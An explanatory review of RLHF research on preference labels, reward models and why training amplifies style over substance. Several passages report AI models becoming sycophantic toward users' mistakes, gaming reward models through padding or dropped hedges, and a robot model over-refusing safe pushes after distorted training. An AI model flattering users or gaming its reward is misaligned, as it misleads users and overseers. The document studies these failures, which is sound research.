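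Hidden context does no such harm if it affects all answers alike. The same paper also proves that the fitted reward puts answers in the same order as their average values when the variation in an answer's value has the same distribution for every answer and is independent from one to the next, as with ordinary random error. The reward can put answers in the wrong order when the variation depends on the answer, as it does when only some people notice a missing warning or need a piece of information. In the paper's example, most customers of a college-admissions chatbot are well off and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training removes information that a minority badly needs.

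Averages would protect that minority, but no method can always recover averages from comparisons, even with unlimited data. Fitting a reward directly to numerical scores, such as an expert's, does recover the average. However, a few people with extreme views can dominate an average. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest predicting a range of values for each answer instead of one. Answer A would get a wide range, from which the developer could learn that raters disagree about it for some reason the data don't contain.

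### What many labels can teach

RLHF has worked even though each label carries little information. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) observe in *RLHF and IIA* that training on "fewer than a hundred thousand bits" of human feedback has greatly improved the usefulness and safety of language models. They mention the figure in passing and don't derive it, but it is consistent with Stiennon's 65,000 comparisons.

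Many labels together can show which quality decided the annotators' choices. If annotators keep choosing answers with warnings, whether the prose is plain or polished, the warnings explain the pattern better than the prose does. This depends on which pairs the dataset contains.

Suppose a developer has 100 comparisons, and the more accurate answer is also the longer one in 90 of them. Those 90 can't show whether annotators prefer accuracy or length, because both preferences favour the same answer. Only the other 10, in which the more accurate answer is shorter, can distinguish the two. Say annotators choose the more accurate answer in 76 of the 90 and in 7 of the 10. A reward model that always prefers the more accurate answer then predicts 83 of the 100 labels correctly, only four more than the 79 predicted by a model that always prefers the longer answer.

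A reward model can also mix the two. Let a be the amount that greater accuracy adds to an answer's reward, and l the amount that greater length adds. When the accurate answer is longer, its lead is a + l, and when it is shorter, its lead is a − l. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the best fit is

a + l = log(76/14) = 1.69

a − l = log(7/3) = 0.85

which gives a = 1.27 and l = 0.42. Length seems to matter about a third as much as accuracy. But if one more annotator had chosen the accurate answer in the group of ten, l would be 0.15, and if one fewer had, it would be 0.64. The standard error of l is about 0.37, so these data are compatible with length not mattering at all and with length mattering nearly as much as accuracy.

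With 1,000 comparisons in the same proportions, 100 would separate accuracy from length, and the standard error would fall to about 0.12. An l of 0.42 would then be clearly different from zero. The best answer to the complaint that a label doesn't contain its reason is that a thousand labels together can reveal it. But if the more accurate answer were longer in every pair, even a million comparisons would reveal only the sum a + l, and any division of that sum between accuracy and length would fit the labels equally well.

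In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) ran this inference on seven real datasets of comparisons and described the reasons in words. They turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then subtracted one answer's list from the other's. They trained a small network to describe each difference using about four features from a set of 32. They then used a language model to write a short description of each feature based on examples, such as "uses emojis", and a regression to estimate how each feature affected an answer's chance of winning after allowing for length.

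These features captured 67% of an ordinary reward model's improvement over chance. Some annotators had written down why they made their choices, and Movva and colleagues used these explanations only as a check. In 60.4% of 5,000 cases, the explanation matched at least one of the pair's four features. When four features were picked at random from those that didn't apply to the pair, the match rate was 33.3%. Much of the agreement therefore comes from descriptions broad enough to fit many explanations. The gap between the two rates is still large, and people's explanations of their own choices aren't a perfect standard.

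The recovered reasons could be used to improve a reward model. In data from LMArena, a website where visitors vote between two models' answers, the strongest pattern was a dislike of refusals. Refusing lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, though many of the refusals were correct responses to toxic requests. Movva and colleagues reversed up to 1,000 of the labels that showed this pattern most strongly and trained a reward model on the changed data. Accuracy on a safety test, where guessing would give 25%, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, and performance on other tests held up.

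This kind of inference can go wrong. In a dataset called Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points. Three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centre or left, so hostility to the environment was an unlikely reason. The researchers read the examples and found that sustainability usually had nothing to do with the question. The annotators probably disliked the irrelevance, but because irrelevance and sustainability went together in this dataset, a reward model trained on it could learn to mark down answers that mention sustainability even when a user asks about it.

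A more basic limit is that the study can't show how often annotators chose an answer because it was right, which makes it less useful for studying the conflict between accuracy and presentation. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems, partly because their numerical representation of an answer was unlikely to record whether it was correct. Their method can still find other preferences, such as a liking for headings or a dislike of refusals.

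*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for recovering the reasons behind people's choices. A language model reads each comparison and suggests principles that might explain it, such as "select the more polite output". The method then merges similar principles, tests each one on the data and keeps those that predict the most choices. To check the final list, the researchers gave it to a language model and asked it to reproduce people's choices on new pairs.

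Language models already share many human tastes, so they could do well on this test without using the list. The researchers therefore also reversed all the human labels. A model without the list agreed with 27% of the reversed labels, while a model with a list derived from 65 reversed comparisons agreed with 66% of new reversed labels. Dozens of labels were therefore enough to convey a preference opposite to the model's own, although about a third of the predictions were still wrong.

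Several lists of principles can explain the same choices equally well, and Findeis and colleagues stress that they can't tell whether annotators used any of them. Some lists for the original labels included a preference for verbose or redundant answers, though the researchers doubt that annotators consciously followed such a rule. A reward model can still learn this preference, because the model is trained to fit the choices, whatever the reasons behind them.

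Recording who made each choice also helps with hidden context. In Community Alignment, which identifies its annotators, Movva and colleagues found that the most divisive feature was whether an answer used paragraphs or bulleted lists. Most people preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Giving each frequent annotator a personal weight for this one feature slightly improved predictions of that person's other choices.

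### When the formula misreads the labels

Labels can contain the right information and still train a model badly if the formula used to interpret them is wrong. Xu and colleagues give an example in which annotators choose from four answers instead of two. Asked whether the physicist Robert Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, GPT-3.5 gave short answers and GPT-4 gave more informative ones. When each comparison had one answer from each model, most annotators preferred GPT-4's, and the fitted reward correctly favoured GPT-4. When each had one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4, most annotators still preferred GPT-4's answers, but the fitted reward favoured GPT-3.5.

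Suppose annotators choose among one short answer and three informative answers that are near-copies of each other. If 70% want an informative answer and don't mind which, each informative answer receives about 23% of the votes and the short one receives 30%. The usual formula for choices among several answers, an extension of Bradley-Terry, gives the highest reward to the answer chosen most often, which here is the short one. The formula assumes that adding a near-copy of an answer takes votes from all the others in proportion, but here the near-copies split one group's votes between them. Each annotator chose sensibly, and someone who knew that the three answers were near-copies could find the 70% majority by adding up their votes.

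*Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a cleaner demonstration. The language model in this study reads a description of a robot arm about to push a cube past a fragile object, and assigns a probability to each of 12 outcomes, such as the cube reaching its target or falling off the table. The researchers know the true probabilities because they simulated every push under 80 combinations of friction, delay and position error. They first trained the model on such probabilities until it was accurate. On new layouts, its estimate of the chance of an accident was off by 2.4 percentage points on average.

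They trained the model further on comparisons from a truthful judge. For each comparison, the simulator picks a real outcome, and the judge chooses whichever of two candidate outcomes is closer to the real outcome. Training with the Bradley-Terry formula treats the chosen outcome as the more probable one and adjusts the model's probabilities to match.

In a simpler case, a cube always ends up on the left or the right, each half the time, and never in the middle. When the judge compares "middle" with "left", "left" wins if the cube went left, and "middle" wins if it went right, because the middle is closer to where the cube ended up. So "middle" wins half its comparisons with "left" and, for the same reason, half with "right". "Left" and "right" also split their comparisons evenly. The best Bradley-Terry fit therefore gives all three outcomes a probability of one third, even though the cube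 never ends up in the middle.

Shi and colleagues measured the same effect in their model. Before training on the comparisons, the model put 0.8% of its probability on outcomes that never occurred in simulations of the same push. After Bradley-Terry training, it put 39.0% on them in one run and 43.1% in another. More data didn't reduce the shift, which was already 33 percentage points with 16 comparisons per situation and was still around 40 with 1,024. The researchers had calculated before training that the formula's best possible fit would put 37.9% of the probability on these outcomes, which is close to the trained model's results.

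They also trained the model on the same comparisons with a formula that included the judge's rule. For each label, the formula adds up the probabilities of the real outcomes that would have led the judge to give it. In the simple case, "middle over left" can only mean that the cube didn't go left. Since "left" loses half the time, its probability must be a half, and the same reasoning gives a half for "right" and zero for "middle". In the full experiment, the model trained this way put only 0.5% or 0.6% of its probability on outcomes that never occurred.

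The failure came from how Bradley-Terry decoded the labels. The judge was truthful, so the labels weren't biased, and they contained enough information, because the second formula learned the correct probabilities from them.

The practical damage was smaller than the distortion. The robot was meant to refuse a push when the predicted chance of an accident was too high. With the threshold chosen for the original model, it wrongly refused in about 13% of situations, up from 1.7%. Choosing a new threshold removed most of the loss, but that required knowing the true probabilities, which the comparisons were supposed to replace. Some of the misplaced probability had gone to physically impossible accidents. When the researchers excluded impossible outcomes, the average loss from refusing or allowing the wrong pushes became small.

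The result doesn't transfer directly to chat assistants, because it comes from one small model in one simulated task, and a chat assistant's reward isn't meant to be the probability of an event. Shi and colleagues call the successful formula a diagnostic tool, not a remedy, because it works only if someone knows the judge's rule. In the medicines example, that rule would have to specify how the annotator weighs a missing warning against a friendly layout and how likely they are to notice that the warning is missing, and a developer who knew all that would hardly need the labels.

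## Why would training on one number change style more than substance?

Suppose a reward model gives higher scores to correct answers and also to warm ones. Training on those scores should make the policy's answers warmer and more often correct, but a common claim about RLHF is that warmth will change far more. The score doesn't show why an answer did well, so training will change whatever is easiest to change, and a friendly opening is easier to produce than a fact the model usually gets wrong.

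Training on one number may change style more than substance because of how often the starting model already gives warm answers and how often it gives correct ones. This matters more than the score covering the whole answer, including the greeting, which is a weaker argument than it sounds.

### One score for every token

The policy-gradient update given earlier, known as REINFORCE, multiplies the gradient of log π(y) by a single advantage. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, log π(y) is the sum of the logs of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so the same advantage applies to every token:

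update = advantage × (gradient for token 1 + gradient for token 2 + …)

Suppose the policy writes "Great question!", then the warning about the two medicines, then a redundant paragraph, and the answer scores well. The update makes all three more probable. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which parts of an answer earned its score. *Harnessing Image Question Dependence for Better VLM Test-time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a rewarded answer can mix tokens that answer the question with generic templates, formatting phrases and unsupported explanations, and that giving them equal credit reinforces them all.

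Some rewards don't make greetings more common. Suppose an answer gets a reward of 1 if it includes the warning and 0 if it doesn't, whether or not it has a greeting. The policy produces four answers, one of which has the warning. With the average reward as the baseline, that answer has an advantage of 0.75 and the others have −0.25 each. If the greeting appears in the answer with the warning and in one of the others, it gets a net push of +0.5. If it appears only in two of the answers without the warning, the push is −0.5. Over many batches these pushes cancel.

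Giving every token equal credit therefore adds noise rather than causing a steady drift towards greetings. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) likewise attributes the high variance of REINFORCE to every token getting the same signal regardless of what it contributed.

Some algorithms divide the credit more finely. PPO trains a value function, which predicts the final reward from the text so far. *OPPO* (2026) defines the ideal credit for a token as how much a perfect version of that prediction changes when the token is added. If the predicted reward is 0.3 before the answer starts, 0.3 after the greeting, 0.8 after the warning and 0.7 after the redundant paragraph, the greeting gets no credit, the warning gets 0.5 and the paragraph gets −0.1. These add up to 0.4, the amount by which the answer's reward exceeded the first prediction.

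GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common method for training models to reason, samples several answers to the same question and compares their rewards instead of using a value function. It then gives every token in an answer the same advantage. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment, Zhang (2026) calls this a crude approximation that still works for shorter outputs. A typical RLHF answer has about 500 tokens, while an agent's work on a programming task can run to more than 100,000. Zhang also notes that researchers still debate how good PPO's token-level predictions are.

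Better credit assignment, whether from a value function or from written feedback, would speed up learning, but it wouldn't stop a shift towards style, because the direction of training over the long run depends on which traits go with high scores. If the reward model gives warmer responses higher scores, a perfect value function will predict a higher reward after a friendly opening and credit the opening for the increase.

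### Which traits grow

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how much training changes the frequency of any trait. Their β multiplies the reward, so it is the reciprocal of the β in the KL penalty used so far. In the earlier notation, their theorem is

average of g after training − average of g before = Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / Z

Here g(y) measures the trait in answer y, for example 1 if the answer is warm and 0 if it isn't. Cov is the covariance over the starting model's answers, and Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the same answers.

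The proof starts from the ideal policy, π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z. The new average of g is therefore the old average of g · exp(r/β), divided by Z. Since Z is the old average of exp(r/β), subtracting the old average of g leaves the covariance of g and exp(r/β) under π₀, divided by Z.

Training makes a trait more common exactly when the trait is positively correlated with the exponentiated reward among the starting model's answers, whether or not it caused the high scores. For example, if answers with headings also tend to contain better information, headings will become more common even if no annotator cared about them.

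For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the formula becomes

change in share = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the share of initial answers with the trait, m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) among answers that have it, and m₀ is the average among answers that don't. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when half of the answers have the trait and only 0.0475 when 5% do. It is zero if the model always or never shows the trait.

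Suppose that 5% of the starting model's answers are correct and 50% are warm, and that the two traits are independent. Each adds 1 to the reward, and β is 1. Training then multiplies the odds of each trait by e, or about 2.72:

share correct = 0.05e / (0.05e + 0.95) = 12.5%

share warm = 0.5e / (0.5e + 0.5) = 73%

The reward gave equal weight to the two traits, but warmth gained 23 percentage points and correctness gained 7.5. The share of answers that were both warm and wrong rose from 47.5% to 64%. The reward contained no error in this example, so the imbalance came entirely from how common each trait was at the start.

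Whether warmth changed more than correctness depends on the measure. The share of correct answers rose 2.5-fold and the share of warm ones rose by less than half, but the odds of each rose by the same factor. A user, however, would notice that the model had become much friendlier and was still wrong seven times out of eight.

The imbalance also depends on how hard the developer optimises.

| β | Correct | Warm |
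|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 50% |
| 1 | 12.5% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 88% |
| 0.25 | 74% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Warmth increases first and then levels off, while most of the gain in correctness comes later. This is because the KL penalty discourages divergence from the starting model, and making every answer warm requires a divergence of at least log 2, or 0.69, while making every answer correct requires at least log 20, or 3.0. In this idealised setting, a trait takes less divergence to spread if the starting model already shows it often.

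Rare traits are even harder to reinforce in real training, because the policy learns only from the answers it samples. If it writes eight answers to a question and each has a 5% chance of being correct, the chance that none is correct is 66%. If each has a 50% chance of being warm, the chance that all eight have the same tone is less than 1%. The policy can therefore learn something about warmth from almost every group of answers, but nothing about correctness from most of them.

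The theorem also applies to each question separately. A model could be correct 5% of the time because it answers one question in twenty perfectly and always gets the rest wrong. Then p(1 − p) for correctness is zero on every question, so reweighting the model's answers can't make it more correct, while warmth still rises to 73%. A small p(1 − p) can also help developers. Shapira and colleagues note that a model that is nearly certain to give the right answer, whatever the user believes, has almost no room to become more sycophantic.

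Training can make correct answers less common even when the reward favors them. Suppose warm answers rarely contradict the user, so only 1% of them are correct, compared with 9% of cool ones. If correctness adds 1 to the reward and warmth adds 3, training at β = 1 lowers the share of correct answers from 5% to 3.7%.

### Signs of this in trained models

In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) investigated which of a model's internal features preference training relies on. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many with a recognisable meaning. They froze two small Gemma models (2 billion and 9 billion parameters) and trained an add-on to fit a dataset of preference comparisons. The add-on could only turn these features up or down. A language model then sorted the features into categories,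 including style (such as lists and punctuation) and what the researchers called alignment (such as honesty and safety).

Disabling the add-on's changes to style features removed 58% of the 2-billion-parameter model's improvement in fitting the preferences, while disabling the changes to alignment features removed 1%. For the larger model, the figures were 21% and 6%. Per feature, style mattered about 37 times as much as alignment in the smaller model and nearly 6 times as much in the larger one.

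This supports the claim only loosely. The preferences came from AI feedback rather than people, and a feature about honesty doesn't show whether an answer is correct. The add-on also badly damaged the models. The larger one's win rate on a chat benchmark fell from 35% to 0.2%, and its score on maths problems fell from 76% to zero. A version of the same model given ordinary training on the same kind of objective scored 78% on the maths problems. The experiment shows that a model can fit many preferences by changing its presentation, but ordinary training may fit them differently.

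Style and substance may not be cleanly separable. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) isolated the simplest changes that alignment training makes to a model's choice of words. Most concerned how to organise an answer, but an opening such as "To find" led the model to work through the problem in steps and reach correct answers more consistently.

*The Imitation Game* (2026) compared a base model's word choices on reasoning and maths benchmarks with those of versions trained either with GRPO or by imitating example answers. Imitation changed much of what the model said and how it presented it. GRPO changed less, mostly how the model reasoned and calculated. Since GRPO gives every token in an answer the same credit, equal credit alone can't be enough to make training change style more than substance.

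### Agreement with a user's mistake

Shapira and colleagues tested their theory on sycophancy. They added signs that the user held a mistaken belief to factual questions. In one prompt, the user asked whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and added, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In others, the user asked whether the assistant was sure of its first answer.

For each prompt, the researchers had a language model write 64 answers with instructions to support the user's view and 64 with instructions to put accuracy first. They then scored the answers with public reward models trained on human comparisons. The accuracy-first answers had the higher average score on most prompts, but the agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30–40% of them. That proportion was similar for reward models with 0.4 billion, 3 billion and 7 billion parameters.

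The average score is the right thing to measure when training is light, because the change in a trait is approximately Cov(g, r)/β. Under heavier training, a few exceptional answers can reverse the direction of the change. Suppose half of the initial answers agree with the user and all of these score 1. Of the answers that correct the user, 5% are excellent and score 3, while the rest score 0, so correcting answers average only 0.15. With β at 1, training raises the share of answers that agree from 50% to 58%. With β at 0.5, that share falls to 26%, because excellent corrections now make up most of the answers.

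The researchers then tested whether the gap in average scores predicted behaviour under best-of-N selection, which draws N answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest reward. Their matching theorem for this method gives the change in a trait g as N · Cov(g, U^(N−1)), where U is the share of the model's answers that score no higher than the given one. On prompts where agreeing with the user's mistake had earned a higher average score, the selected answers agreed more often as N grew. On the other prompts, they agreed less often. A published PPO-trained version of the same model was also more sycophantic than the version it started from.

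A reward model that scores agreement higher will tend to pick it, which makes the best-of-N result less surprising. But the researchers had measured the gap on answers from a different language model, so the test does show that the gap carries over between models. A bigger problem is that the two sets of instructions may have changed more than agreement. The supportive answers may also have been more encouraging or less hedged, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't control for length or the intensity of sentiment. Some of the 30–40% may therefore reflect tone rather than agreement.

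### Three causes of a bad result

In the example with 5% correct and 50% warm, warmth gained more even though the reward was right. A wrong reward can make matters worse. The remedy depends on the cause, since the labels may not have recorded the raters' reasons, training may have optimized an imperfect reward too far, or the raters may have preferred the wrong answers.

When two traits usually appear together, as accuracy and length did in the earlier example, labels don't show which one decided the rater's choice. Suppose raters value correctness and warmth at 1 each, but the reward model, trained on pairs in which the correct answer was nearly always the warm one, assigns 0.5 to correctness and 1.5 to warmth. Training at β = 1 then makes 82% of answers warm and only 8% correct. The developer could fix this by asking raters to compare cool, correct answers with warm, wrong ones. It would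 also help if raters noted which quality decided each choice.

Over-optimisation has a different remedy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the classic measurement of it. They let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for the human raters and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked both scores. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the true score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the true score followed

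d · (a − b · d) for best-of-N

d · (a − b · log d) for reinforcement learning

where a and b are constants fitted to each experiment. Under best-of-N, the true score peaks at d = a/(2b), so halving b doubles the distance the policy can safely move. Larger reward models generally had a smaller b, and training them on more comparisons also gave better true scores.

The raters in this experiment couldn't be biased, because the experiment treated their scores as the truth. Gao and colleagues say that a mismatch between the labels and what people want is a separate problem, which their experiment leaves out.

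For true quality to fall, the reward model's errors must get worse as the policy moves away from familiar answers. Random error alone isn't enough. If each score were true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance, true quality would still rise by half a point on average for each extra point of score. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on answers in which greater length always meant higher quality. The model learns to reward length, and the policy keeps adding it after it has stopped helping. Over-optimisation happens in a case like this because the labels didn't record whether raters wanted length or information, an omission that did little harm until training produced unusually long answers.

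Not every imperfect reward leads to a rise and fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that the outcome depends on whether the reward's errors are linked to the behaviour that training favours.

The problem also occurs without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on comparisons, such as DPO. Models that were smaller, or that were kept closer to their starting point, relied more on simple features such as length. This is what we would expect if models learn the easiest traits first.

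Stopping training earlier helps with over-optimisation. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, quoted by Willison (2024), said that developers can't run RLHF for long before the model learns to game the reward model, which he called "just a vibe check". In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty worked like stopping early and gave no better true score at a given distance from the starting model, although they warn that this result may depend on their settings. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the penalty as a way to limit the damage from a bad reward without correcting the reward itself.

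How far training can usefully go depends on the data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the improvement in true reward that grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, moving further can't be expected to help. They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The √log M curve fitted the best achieved improvement very closely, though log M without the square root fitted nearly as well. If the theory is right, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit by only about 41%.

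Strictly, the theory counts only comparisons relevant to the question, which may further disadvantage substance. A reward model can learn that people like warmth from comparisons on any topic, but only a few comparisons will show which drug interactions are dangerous. If correct answers are rare at first, the model must also move further from its starting policy to produce them. A developer who stops training early to avoid over-optimisation may therefore get most of the available warmth but little of the available correctness.

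Stopping early or recording reasons won't correct the raters' own preferences. Suppose raters value correctness at 1 and warmth at 2, and the reward model learns this perfectly. Training at β = 1 makes 88% of answers warm and 12.5% correct, and notes from the raters would only show that the reward matches their preferences. More labels won't help either. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, explain that independent errors average out over many labels, but a shift in the same direction doesn't and becomes part of the reward. They suspect that stressful working conditions cause such shifts among paid raters and propose a way to check, but don't yet have data.

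Shapira and colleagues think that sycophancy comes from raters' preferences, not from a failure to learn them. In their theory, with unlimited data and preferences that fit the Bradley-Terry formula, the average reward gap between agreeing and correcting answers equals the average log-odds with which raters prefer agreement. Their experiment can't confirm this, because they scored finished reward models without examining the labels used to train them. Some of the gap could arise because the labels don't record raters' reasons. If agreeing answers in the training data also tended to be better written, a reward model could learn to reward agreement when raters had preferred the writing.

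If they are right, collecting richer feedback from the same raters might not remove sycophancy. A rater who likes supportive answers might write "this one is kinder", and the developer could then give kindness less weight. But a rater who shares the user's belief that muscle turns into fat would give an answer that agrees a high mark for accuracy, and might explain in detail why it is correct. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this second kind of bias is strongest when the person who asked the question also judges the answers, so they expect less sycophancy if someone else judges. They haven't tested this.

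## What have experiments found about length, tone and agreement?

Researchers have studied length, tone and agreement at different stages of training. Some studies record which answers people choose, others record how a reward model scores answers, and others compare a policy's answers before and after training. A result at one stage may not hold at the next. For example, people may prefer long answers only slightly, while a reward model trained on their choices scores long answers much higher than short ones.

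### Length

The best-known evidence on length comes from *A Long Way to Go*, in which Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used PPO to train models with 7 billion parameters on three datasets. WebGPT contains people's choices between long answers to general questions. Stack contains pairs of answers from a technical question site, where the answer with more upvotes counts as preferred. RLCD contains replies that a language model wrote under instructions to be either helpful or unhelpful, and those written to be helpful count as preferred without anyone judging them.

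The policies wrote longer answers after training on all three. To see how much of the gain in reward came from the extra length, the researchers grouped answers from before and after training by length, in 20-token ranges, and compared the rewards within each group. If training had improved answers of a given length, the average reward in that group would have risen.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
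| Average length before training (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after training (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain that remains at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| How often the longer answer is the preferred one in the data | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and reward among answers to one prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

On WebGPT, 98% of the gain came from writing longer answers. That figure is less reliable than it looks, because training changed the lengths so much that few length groups contained answers from both before and after. When a stronger KL penalty held the average length to 120 tokens, 15% of the gain remained at equal length. The share remaining on Stack is probably higher because its answers were already close to the length limit before training.

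The last two rows of the table show how a small preference can grow. People chose the longer WebGPT answer only 55.7% of the time, but the reward model's scores had a 0.72 correlation with length. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 55.7% preference corresponds to a reward lead of 0.23. With the KL weight of 0.04 that the researchers used, that lead is enough for the ideal policy to multiply the odds of a longer answer by about 300.

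Singhal and colleagues also tracked what the reward models learned from each pair of answers. The models remained uncertain about most pairs. In most of the pairs they became confident about, the longer answer was labelled better. When a model was confidently wrong, it was usually because the shorter answer was labelled better.

The researchers then threw away the learned reward and trained policies on length alone, with the reward

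1 − |length/L − 1|

where L is a target length, such as 156 tokens for WebGPT. These policies beat the starting model about as often as the ones trained on the learned reward did: 56% against 58% on WebGPT, 59% against 58% on Stack and 64% against 63% on RLCD.

Length alone doesn't seem to explain the judges' preferences. The WebGPT policy trained on length averaged only 118 tokens per answer, while choosing the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave an average of 141 tokens and a win rate of 48%. Removing the KL penalty from the length-only training made WebGPT answers even longer and cut the win rate to 53%. The researchers suspect that the penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to become more descriptive to reach the target length. The judges in all these comparisons were also language models simulating human preferences. The experiment shows that the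 learned rewards were hardly more useful than a simple rule about length, but not that length by itself fools readers.

Some raters show no preference for length on average. In the comparisons that Bansal and colleagues collected from people, preferred and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words. When people rated answers separately, those that scored 7 averaged 48.3 words and those that scored 3 averaged 49.7. However, all the answers came from one model with a limit of 128 tokens, so none could be very long. Equal averages could also hide a preference for longer answers to some questions and shorter answers to others. The researchers warn against concluding that people never prefer longer answers.

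Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested an older reward model, based on the language model DeBERTa, and four recent ones that score at or near the top of a standard benchmark. They took a set of school maths problems and prepared three answers to each: a correct one (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184 words) and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). A reward model that scored answers only on correctness would rank the correct answer above the incorrect one equally often with or without padding.

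The older model did no better than chance when the answers had ordinary lengths, but it usually chose the correct answer when that answer was padded. A developer who tested it only on long correct answers would have thought it could check maths. Several of the recent models were instead more likely to score a wrong answer above a correct one when the correct one was padded. Their developers had chosen training data to remove the earlier bias towards long answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

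The direction can vary within one reward model. Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the recent models that penalised padding in maths, tended to give longer answers higher scores on a benchmark of mixed tasks (a correlation of 0.27), though some of those answers may have been better. The older model's correlation on the same benchmark was 0.61.

Fein and colleagues also had the reward models score 64 answers to each of a set of general prompts. The correlation between length and reward among answers to the same prompt averaged 0.10 in absolute value across the five models, far below the 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal's team measured in 2023. The two studies used different prompts and policies, so the comparison is rough, but length probably affects scores much less in current reward models than in those early ones.

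Whether training favours long or short answers therefore depends on the preference data and the reward model. The 2026 study did not train any policies, so it does not show whether a policy trained on one of the recent reward models would become too terse.

### Tone and confidence

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, had people evaluate 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. One group marked which of ten kinds of error each text contained. A different group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they liked. The researchers then fitted a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall score.

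Refusing to answer lowered the score most. Factual errors and misrepresenting the request also lowered it, but by much less. The people giving overall scores may not have cared much about factual errors or may not have noticed them.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write either with authority or in a cautious, uncertain way, and collected 1,500 more texts. They carefully checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves and compared the results with the crowdworkers' marks. The crowdworkers often missed factual errors, and they missed more of them when the text was assertive.

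The crowdworkers reported more factual errors in the cautious texts than in ordinary texts, apparently because of the cautious tone. The researchers, however, found fewer errors in the cautious texts, which tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers acknowledge that their own checks are not strictly unbiased.

This bias is in the judgement itself, and asking about factual accuracy separately didn't remove it. In the first experiment too, a poor overall impression affected crowdworkers' answers to specific questions. The researchers sometimes swapped in a text that answered a different request. The crowdworkers rightly called it irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in it, although neither depends on the request.

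Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and overall quality scores, but they couldn't tell whether assertiveness raised the scores or better texts also sounded more assertive. Complex language had a correlation of 0.53 with quality. The preference for it was partly justified, because the researchers' own checks found fewer factual errors in the more complex texts.

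Their evidence about training is preliminary. Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF on a large amount of preference data, sounded more assertive than other models whose texts got the same quality scores. But the models came from different companies and differed in much more than their use of RLHF. A cleaner test would compare the same model before and after RLHF.

Reward models also favour confidence. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers in four sets of questions on general knowledge, reasoning and maths. All five reward models scored direct answers above hedged ones, which is reasonable when both are correct, but they did the same when both were wrong. Their accuracy in choosing correct answers over wrong ones fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answers contained the hedge. A language model trained on such scores could gain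 reward by dropping its hedges whether or not its answers were correct.

The same researchers then added a label of low, medium or high confidence to the correct answers. Ideally, a reward model would favour "high" on questions where it could identify the correct answer and "low" where it couldn't. The correlation between the label a model favoured and whether it identified the correct answer was 0.35 for the best of the five models and almost zero for the older DeBERTa model.

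Cheerfulness has a smaller effect. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) studied a small DeBERTa-based reward model trained partly on hh-rlhf, Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. It used a language model to rewrite 1% of the pairs in a different tone while preserving their meaning. The reward model agreed with the human choice on 74% of pairs before the rewriting and on 71% of the rewritten pairs.

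Of the features the researchers tested, only a change in how positive the text sounded made errors significantly more likely. The odds that the reward model would switch to the wrong answer rose by a factor of 1.13 when the preferred answer became less positive, and by 1.12 when the rejected answer became more positive. These effects are small. If 10% of pairs would have switched anyway, a factor of 1.13 raises that to about 11.2%.

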